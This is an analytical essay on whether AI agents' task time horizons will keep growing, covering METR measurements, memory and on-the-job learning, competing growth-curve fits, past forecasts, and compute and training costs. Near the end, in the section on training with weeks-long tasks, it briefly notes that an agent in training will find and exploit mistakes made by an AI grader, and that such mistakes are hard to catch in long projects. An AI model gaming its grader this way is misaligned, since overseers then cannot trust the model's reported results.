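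Written reasoning removed this weakness. Models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning rarely referred back to those answers. Written reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers, while R1, the version that reasons first, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an 80% success rate, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Having a model answer many times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly.

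These results suggest that a good part of the growth in horizons came from teaching models to reason in writing, on top of the gains from making them larger. Both kinds of improvement can continue, but longer reasoning uses more computing power for every task. The experiment doesn't show how much either one contributed to METR's trend, because adding numbers is far simpler than software work. Sinha and colleagues say that doing better on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient.

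*LEAD* (2026), a paper on long puzzles and algorithms whose individual steps are easy, is less optimistic about increasing model size alone. It argues that larger models make fewer errors per step but still accumulate them, and that a model can stay on course over a long task only by breaking it into parts. The two papers agree that a model can fail at a long task even when it knows how to do every step. Such failures look fixable, since better training and ways of organising the work have reduced them.

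### Keeping a plan together

Long projects also need a plan, and some researchers doubt that language models can maintain one. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking", because they fail once a puzzle becomes long enough. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models in those tests evidently had the correct plan, because they followed it for many steps before going wrong. Their own experiment supports this, since models that were given the whole plan failed in the same way.

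That answers the objection only for plans that stay fixed, and plans in real projects change. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Agents now do a good deal of this work. They complete half of the 27-hour tasks on METR's benchmark, as well as the much larger software projects that Redwood Research describes, and they couldn't do so without revising their plans many times. In most of those tasks, however, an agent can run tests to see whether it has gone off course. It gets much less feedback of this kind when the goal is vague or depends on someone's judgment, so these successes are weaker evidence about month-long work in general.

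### Learning on the job

The most influential argument that long tasks differ in kind from short ones comes from *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for the show, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these short language tasks. A human editor might start no better, but would improve over six months by noticing what the audience liked and working out what had gone wrong, whereas the model stays at its first-day level.

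Users can write better instructions, but Patel thinks that can't replace practice. Nobody would learn to play the saxophone, however good the written notes, if the teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and gave the notes to another who had never touched the instrument.

If Patel is right, METR's benchmark could miss the problem. Its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, so they require little of what an employee learns over months. The length of tasks that agents can complete on the benchmark could keep doubling while agents remained as inexperienced as new hires. This limitation would matter most in projects that take weeks or months.

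Two tests from 2026 support Patel's description of the models. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* had models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game, up to 30 times in a row. The models had the rules, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement from the first game to the last, and completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who completed 20 out of 21. They scored somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started better.

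The models also made poor use of their practice games. A player's choice of cards can double the highest possible score, but the models tried few combinations, and Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many as some older models. A strategy guide by an experienced player raised their results by between 2 and 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more, so the original failure was partly due to the first guide's advice. The researchers warn that different tools or a different set-up might reveal learning that they missed.

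*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents learned a little from one problem to the next, but not much. It tests them on sequences of problems in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and sales, where agents can learn something from each problem that helps with later ones. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the labels change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

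To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its past experience, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the experience produced. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without past experience and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, gained 25.4%. Agents often drew hasty conclusions from the first few problems and kept to them even after feedback showed they were wrong.

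The difference between the two tests may come from what each required the agent to learn. An agent can write down a fact about a database and look it up later. Knowing when to retreat in a card game is more of a skill, because a player can read the advice and still play badly. If so, agents will learn a company's facts and conventions well before they develop its employees' judgment.

Even Patel, the best-known advocate of the view that this barrier matters, expects the short-task period to end within about a decade, perhaps abruptly. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, a job that would take a competent manager a week, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person, in any office work, by 2032. Patel thought that less than a quarter of office jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped altogether, but that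 the value of models would jump once they could learn at work, because every copy could share what the others had learned.

### Remembering across sessions

Memory is a simpler problem than learning, but the two overlap. A model can improve a good deal within one session. When Patel was writing an essay with a model and rewrote its bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones got better, but it lost what it had learned about Patel's style when the session ended. Some coding tools handle long sessions by replacing the conversation with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would then undo improvements they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for them.

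Storing more information and retrieving it when needed has so far worked less well than keeping everything in the model's context. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, giving a model the complete record of its work beat the systems built to manage memory. One such system, ACE, cost more to run than any other and achieved only 8.6% of the possible improvement. Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 25.4% to 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes.

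A complete record has limits too. A month of work would produce a great deal of text, and the record eventually outgrows what a model can take in at once. It also preserves every mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns made models that don't reason in writing less likely to repeat their errors. A good memory therefore has to leave some things out, and the difficulty seems to be choosing what to keep.

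Some evidence suggests that this is solvable with the models companies already have. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) left a model unchanged and gave it an external memory. After each piece of work, the system turned the outcome and any corrections into written rules that the model could look up later. In simulated banking work, this ordinary feedback was enough for the system to learn from. Such rules suit banking, where much of the job is following procedures, better than they suit Patel's essays.

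### People divide long projects too

Barak's main reason for doubting a lasting barrier is that people already divide long projects into shorter parts. They sleep, take breaks and hand work to one another, so each part has to be something a person can pick up and finish separately. Barak points out that organisations plan in days, weeks, months and quarters for this reason, and believes that even Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, divided the work into intermediate results. Once AI can handle the longest piece that people don't divide further, it might be able to imitate any number of people working for any length of time. Its time horizon would then mean little, because longer tasks could be split into pieces it can handle.

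Barak's argument is more plausible than the claim that any long job can be cut into very short ones, which Epoch AI showed to be absurd with its example of one-second tasks. His argument requires only pieces of the size that companies already hand from one employee to another, with the documents and meetings that make the handover possible. It also suggests that horizons could rise sharply after passing some threshold, perhaps a day or a week. METR's measurements show no such jump so far, although its best figure, 27 hours, is already more than three working days.

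Splitting a long task into pieces doesn't stop errors from compounding, however. A working month has about 21 days, so an agent that completes each day's piece 95% of the time completes all of them only 34% of the time. Checking each piece and retrying failures would help a lot if the attempts were independent. With an 80% success rate per attempt and up to three attempts per piece, the agent would finish the month's work 84% of the time. But METR's agents tend to fail repeatedly at tasks they fail once, so a second attempt often needs a different approach, a smaller piece or a person's help. Someone also has to notice the failure, which is harder with a bad plan than with code that doesn't run.

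People also remember more from one part of a task to the next than any handover document contains. Wiles could divide his proof into parts, but he chose which part to attempt next by remembering what he had tried on previous days. An organisation that replaced all its staff with equally clever strangers every morning would struggle with a month-long project, however carefully it divided the work. How badly it would struggle depends on how much of the job its staff could write down. For a large software project with good tests, that may be nearly everything, and Barak's argument is strongest there. For running a team or choosing what to build, agents probably need better memory and learning before dividing the work helps much.

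## Does the growth curve show signs of levelling off?

If agents lack something that long projects need, the time horizon METR measures should eventually stop doubling. Forecasters have fitted three kinds of curve to the data. An exponential doubles at a constant pace and eventually passes every task length. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, looks like an exponential at first, then flattens out at a ceiling. If that ceiling is a few hours, the short-horizon period could last indefinitely, but if it is several years of work, the period ends almost as soon as it would under an exponential. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the period ends sooner.

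The data available in early 2026 weren't enough to distinguish these shapes. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four curves to METR's results, and all four predicted the agents' passes and fails about equally well. But the curves gave very different forecasts of how long a task agents would be able to complete with 50% success.

| Shape of growth | Reaches one month | 95% interval | Reaches 125 years |
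|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law (slightly faster than exponential) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| S-shaped | almost never | none | almost never |

The one-month dates are late partly because they seem to be based on all of the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month rather than 167 working hours. Acceleration moves the one-month date by less than a year but the 125-year date by more than two years. The length of the short-horizon period depends far more on whether there is a low ceiling than on whether growth accelerates.

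### A curve that peaks at about three hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's data as well as continued exponential growth does. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted this curve:

*h* = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is a model's 50% horizon, *d* is its release date, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. γ is the ceiling, and the two δ values set how steeply the curve rises and when. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and flattens after it. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

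The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but doubling the curve's value at the inflection date, its halfway point, gives a rough figure. According to tdo, METR's scores at the time were 92 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before that date, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released a month after it. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

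One model had apparently passed that ceiling before the paper appeared. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the paper's data end just before that model. This measurement doesn't refute the curve by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve, because its interval starts at 5.3 hours. METR had changed the tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at 5.2 hours, still below that interval. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, on harder tasks, is eight times the original ceiling.

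The sigmoid fitted the older data well largely because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimises it in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve gives 10 minutes for a model that scored 5, and 142 minutes for one that scored 137. Both errors are five minutes, but the first is a factor of two and the second is under 4%. Fitting in minutes therefore makes the curve depend almost entirely on the newest models, and little on the years when horizons grew from seconds to minutes. On this measure, the sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was not meant to minimise errors in minutes. They also acknowledge that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

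Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a factor for its skill at written reasoning, and each of the two follows its own S-curve. The fit puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. They prove that a product of several S-curves, spaced out in time, grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve flattens, and stops growing after the last one does. On this account, reasoning kept the horizon growing after basic ability began to level off, and continued growth would require another breakthrough of similar size.

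The second model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until 3 July 2026 and then falls below it. By November the actual horizon was about twice what the original trend implied, which put it above both forecasts. Either reasoning had more room to improve than the model allowed, or something else began to drive the growth.

The forecast failed, but the general point still holds. A long exponential can be a series of S-curves, and it lasts only while new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues themselves call continued exponential growth plausible, and say that choosing between the two views requires knowledge of the technology because the data alone are not enough.

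### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

A worked example shows how wildly. Let *E* be the horizon under pure exponential growth and *C* the ceiling. A logistic curve that starts out along the exponential is then

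*h* = *E* × *C* ÷ (*E* + *C*)

The table compares two such curves, with ceilings of 200 hours (a little over a working month) and 2,000 hours (a working year). The exponential passes through 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months.

| Months from November 2026 | Exponential | Ceiling of 200 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −22 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
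| −11 | 3.4 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 0 | 27 hours | 24 hours | 27 hours |
| +11 | 216 hours | 104 hours | 195 hours |
| +22 | 1,728 hours | 179 hours | 927 hours |
| +36 | 27,648 hours | 199 hours | 1,865 hours |

The two S-curves never differ by more than 11% over almost two years of past data, yet one ends up ten times as high as the other. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. According to its January note, Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

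The formula also implies that levelling off would be detectable only late. An S-curve that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling falls short of the exponential by that same percentage. At a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is 10%, which METR couldn't detect. At half the ceiling it is 50%, about the size of METR's usual error for a single model. Measuring a series of models would reveal the bend somewhat sooner. The measurements therefore rule out ceilings that models have clearly passed, such as 200 minutes, but provide little evidence about a ceiling of 100 or 200 hours.

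The choice of unit also makes it hard to judge whether growth is slowing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. No such scale exists for AI. For example, a steady gain in ability would look like a burst of growth across the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and like a slowdown afterwards. Extrapolating hours is therefore risky, but the problem matters less for deciding when the short-horizon period has ended, since that end point is itself a number of hours.

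### When each doubling gets easier

The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that longer tasks require fewer and fewer new skills. Redwood Research observes that a project of a few years takes the same skills as one of a few months, but a project of several months takes skills that a day's or a week's work doesn't. Going from one year to two would then be much easier than going from one day to two, although both are doublings. An AI that could do whatever people can do, over any length of time, would also have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach by a finite date. But this last point assumes that such an AI will arrive, which people who expect a plateau deny.

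Cotra and Barak both point out that people already split long projects into shorter pieces. If that always worked, agents that could reliably do, say, 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that it fully works, since dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can do without seeing the whole might take two months. She still expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap to run and can keep at tedious work, which lets them keep far better records than human teams do.

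Accelerating growth would shorten the time to demanding end points much more than the time to near ones. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would become infinite after 36 months, but going from 27 hours to one working month would still take 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 at a constant pace. Reaching an end point nine doublings away, roughly the distance to month-long tasks at 99% success, would take 22 months instead of 32.

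When the acceleration starts also matters. Redwood Research expected it to have little effect before AI could do month-long tasks 80% of the time, partly because a plain exponential still fitted the data well and partly because AI would probably have to handle longer tasks than people do before its skills became fully general. In August 2025 it put the chance that acceleration would double the average pace before that point at 10% or 15%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put it at about 35%. In one version of that group's forecasting model, changing only how quickly doublings get easier could move the arrival of the first AI able to replace a company's programmers from 2028 to 2050.

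The best-known use of such a curve is *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Its chart projected an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August, a reader in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the curve. At the end of the year, METR estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the projected figure.

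However, the chart was wrong because the group had graphed a faster trajectory than its model produced, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Measured against a central trajectory that matched the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the predicted speed. The prediction was close, but this isn't evidence of acceleration, because a faster-than-exponential curve also looks like an ordinary exponential early on. The scenario did worse on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%.

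Growth in METR's data sped up around 2024, but perhaps only once. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Redwood Research thought the faster growth of 2025 could be a single jump that came with o3. If doubling times had kept shrinking, the latest estimate should be below the 2.9 months that METR found for 2024 and 2025. It is 3.6 months, although the interval is wide and the tasks have changed. A single switch to a faster exponential explains these figures at least as well as continuous acceleration.

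Growth could also accelerate because AI speeds up the research that produces the next models. The AI Futures Project now bases most of its case on this effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Several forecasters made numerical predictions of the horizon early enough to check against METR's measurements, which are in the last column. The November 2026 figure comes from the new, harder tasks.

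| Prediction | Made in | What it implied | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's fast scenario | early 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| *AI 2027*, as wrongly graphed | April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | about 42 minutes |
| Redwood Research's revised forecast | August 2025 | 16 to 24 hours by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |
| Cotra's first median | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | up to 27 hours in November |
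| Ge and colleagues' sigmoid | February 2026 | never much above 200 minutes | up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | up to 27 hours in November |

Redwood Research revised its forecast to a doubling time of about 170 days. The range in the table depends on whether the count starts from GPT-5's score on METR's original or second set of tasks.

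Predictions close to the existing trend did best. Predictions of a leap were several times too high, and the sigmoid forecast was too low by a factor of eight. The six predictions are a small sample and they overlap, but they don't support the idea that forecasters have consistently been too cautious or too bold.

Cotra revised her forecast after a single measurement. In January, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. She guessed 24 in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. The November figure is far below her second guess, but that guess was about tasks like those in METR's suite at the time, and it may still hold for them. She said her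 colleagues might struggle to make new tasks hard enough to measure the agents. METR's new tasks are harder, so the same model probably scores lower on them.

The change of tasks also makes it harder to judge the one prediction of a slowdown that might be coming true. According to a forecast posted in early 2026, the doubling time would lengthen back to about seven months during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 30 hours in November, close to the 27 hours that METR reported.

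However, constant fast growth fits the data almost as well. If the best models' time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months to reach 27 hours in early September, a plausible release date, it would have been about 7 hours in February, which is within Opus 4.6's wide interval. METR's trend on the new tasks also supports constant fast growth, since its interval for the doubling time excludes seven months. But a line fitted through many models can miss a bend in the last few months.

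The next year of measurements should distinguish a 3.6-month doubling time from a seven-month one. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the faster rate gives about 110 hours at the end of June 2027 and the slower one gives 56, still only a factor of two apart. By November 2027 the figures would be about 270 hours and 90, which METR could tell apart if it has enough tasks of that length.

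## Could the cost of computing power and training stop the growth?

Companies train their models with enormous amounts of compute (computing operations), and the time horizon has grown as they have bought more. If long tasks take far more compute to learn than short ones, growth could stall at day-long tasks because nobody can afford the next step. Cotra's biological anchors report contains an early and precise version of this argument.

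### Why long tasks looked unaffordable

Cotra estimated the cost of training a brain-sized model to do the hardest tasks people do, as Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* sums up her method. Her formula is quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum discussion of the report:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and *H* is the effective horizon length, or feedback delay, in subjective seconds. The last two terms give the number of examples, which rises with the model's size, *P*. Training computation is proportional to *H*, so examples that take a thousand times longer require a thousand times more computation.

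If a model performs 10^14 operations per subjective second and needs 10^12 examples, training on one-second examples takes 10^26 operations. Training takes 10^29 operations with 1,000-second examples (about 17 minutes) and 10^32 with million-second examples (about 12 days). Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years, so a company that can train on one-second examples today would have to wait 8.6 years to train on 12-day ones. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the wait would be 15 years.

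### How companies avoided the cost

Companies built AI that can complete 27-hour tasks while spending far less than this. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model predicts the next word fragment in a huge body of text and gets feedback on every fragment. On Cotra's scale, *H* for pretraining is about a third of a subjective second. But the text includes reports, code and arguments that people produced over weeks or years, so the model learns something about long projects without working through any. Some skills also carry over from short tasks to longer ones, as they did for OpenAI's Dota system.

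Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. A pretrained model already succeeds at some tasks, so it needs far fewer attempts than a model that starts from nothing, and a company can make each attempt much longer. The gains have been large. Faisal compares three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was almost identical. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, lower than o1 and o3.

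Cotra's formula still applies to skills that a model can't learn from text or from shorter tasks, and someone has to pay for the long training examples those skills require.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

A newer version of the worry doesn't depend on feedback delays. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observed that the time horizon of OpenAI's models and the compute OpenAI used for research and training had both grown exponentially for years, at nearly the same rate. They asked what would happen to the horizon if compute growth slowed.

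In their model, the horizon *h* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms. If *A* doubles, a company gets the same result from half the operations. Steady growth in both compute and the horizon implies a simple relationship:

growth of *h* = *s* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Here *s* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. "Growth" means the exponential rate, so if something quadruples every year, halving its growth would make it double every year.

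Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use compute *E*. They also get harder to improve as the easy ideas run out:

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^*p* ÷ *A*^*q*

More experiments speed up progress, but the resulting rise in *A* then slows it down again. Growth settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast, which means that *q* × growth of *A* equals *p* × growth of *E*. If a company also keeps the same split between training and experiments, *C* and *E* grow as fast as its total compute, and the two equations combine into one:

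growth of *h* = *s* × (1 + *p* ÷ *q*) × growth of total compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves, and each doubling takes twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *p* ÷ *q* at OpenAI, so the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. Because *s* is low, doubling the horizon with algorithms held fixed would take 4.6 times the compute, rather than twice the compute as in Cotra's formula, but better algorithms made up the difference.

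The evidence for a constant *s* comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes built with the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size suited its training data. But the relationship flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks.

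Whitfill and colleagues based their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth continues at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. They measured the delays relative to the old seven-month trend.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
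| One-week tasks, 50% success, if *s* falls as compute rises | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. If the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay to week-long tasks more than triples, as the last row shows.

The biggest assumption is that algorithmic progress is limited by compute and not by research labour, which rules out AI speeding up its own research. Including human researchers in the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers could change it a lot. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of a recent speed-up to AI itself. After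 accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

### What the current figures imply

Recent data fit this model badly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Since 2.5 is close to the square root of 6, the exponential growth rate has about halved. If chip sales were the right input, the doubling time should have risen from seven months to about fourteen, but METR's measurements show it falling to under four.

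Chip sales are an imperfect input, though, because the horizon depends on how much computing power the leading companies use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. With fourfold growth in compute, the formula implies that the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year. That matches the original trend but is far below the tenfold growth that METR reported in November. Compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year to explain tenfold growth in the horizon, and no estimate is close to that rate.

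Something other than compute must have improved faster than the formula allows. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. That alone doesn't refute the model, in which *A* already accounts for about half of the growth. The effect of slower compute growth depends on where better algorithms come from. If they come from experiments, algorithmic progress will slow too, after a delay. If they come mostly from better training data or researchers' better ideas, the horizon could keep growing quickly on much less new compute.

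Nobody knows the split, partly because estimates of *A* are so uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues put its growth at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to only about 1.9-fold a year, but Patel and Han used tiny models and left out reinforcement learning.

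Small experiments probably miss part of the gain from new algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help more in bigger training runs. In a made-up example, one design is 1.1 times as efficient as another in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If many innovations follow this pattern, companies that stopped making their runs bigger would lose some algorithmic progress, even if they had plenty of compute for experiments.

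There are also signs that better pretraining no longer improves ability at a fixed rate. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), but capabilities didn't speed up to match. Researchers disagree about what this means, but it makes forecasting horizons from any formula fitted to pretrained models risky, because the forecasts could be too long or too short.

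### How long can compute keep growing this fast?

For now, the leading companies' spending on compute is still growing faster than the market's. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing power grows faster than spending.

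Borrowing money for computing power has been easier than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. The company announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of that debt, and lenders charged 8.5% on the riskiest unguaranteed part, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part. The biggest buyers of chips also have less room to increase spending than they used to. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

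The world's supply of chips sets a firmer limit. OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow it fourfold a year, while the total grows threefold, have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep the total growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

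Compute growth at the leading companies will probably slow within a few years, unless AI transforms the economy first. Epoch AI doesn't expect a "wall" when growth slows. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, they would keep adding chips for years, each generation better than the last, and researchers could keep improving models with the compute they had.

### Training on tasks that last weeks

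Reinforcement learning brings back a version of Cotra's problem. A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took. A month-long task takes a person 10,000 times as long as a one-minute task, and if the agent's work grows in proportion, it needs 10,000 times as much computation for each bit. If the agent almost always fails, it learns very little from each mark.

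The compute may still be affordable. Suppose an agent writes 5 million word fragments while attempting a 27-hour task, and each takes 2 × 10^11 operations. One attempt then takes 10^18 operations, and a million attempts take 10^24, or 1% of a 10^26-operation training run. At the same rate, a million attempts at month-long tasks would take about 6% of such a run, and at year-long tasks about 74%. These rough, illustrative figures leave out the computers that run the software the agent is working on, as does Cotra's formula. Even so, it doesn't look like compute would keep companies from training on month-long tasks. The supply of compute for running agents is also growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

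Waiting for results could be a bigger problem. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it needs about 33 hours for a task that takes a person a working month. A training process with 1,000 rounds of such tasks, each using the results of the one before, would take 3.8 years. With one-hour tasks, it would take just over a week. Extra chips let a company run more attempts at once but don't make each attempt faster. Companies will presumably overlap the rounds, use fewer of them, and score an agent's work partway through, but none of these helps when the feedback comes slowly, as with the redesigned payment page.

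Building the tasks also costs money. The million-dollar estimate for timing people on new benchmark tasks works out to about $300 an hour. At that rate, having two people do each of 5,000 month-long tasks would cost about half a billion dollars. That is a lot for a benchmark, but only around 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. Training tasks don't need to be timed on people, so the real cost could be much lower.

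Checking results costs more when a program can't do it. If an expert needs one day to check a month of work, checking 100,000 attempts takes 400 working years and costs about $240 million, and checking a million costs about $2.4 billion. Companies would therefore have to let AI models do most of the checking. That might work well, but an agent in training will find and exploit any mistakes the checking model makes, and people have more trouble catching those mistakes in a month-long project than in a short one.

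The last concern is that companies may be losing the ability to improve models cheaply by scaling up reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total cost. When it takes half the budget, the same increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Spending on reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The early-2026 forecast that the doubling time would return to seven months was based on this reasoning.

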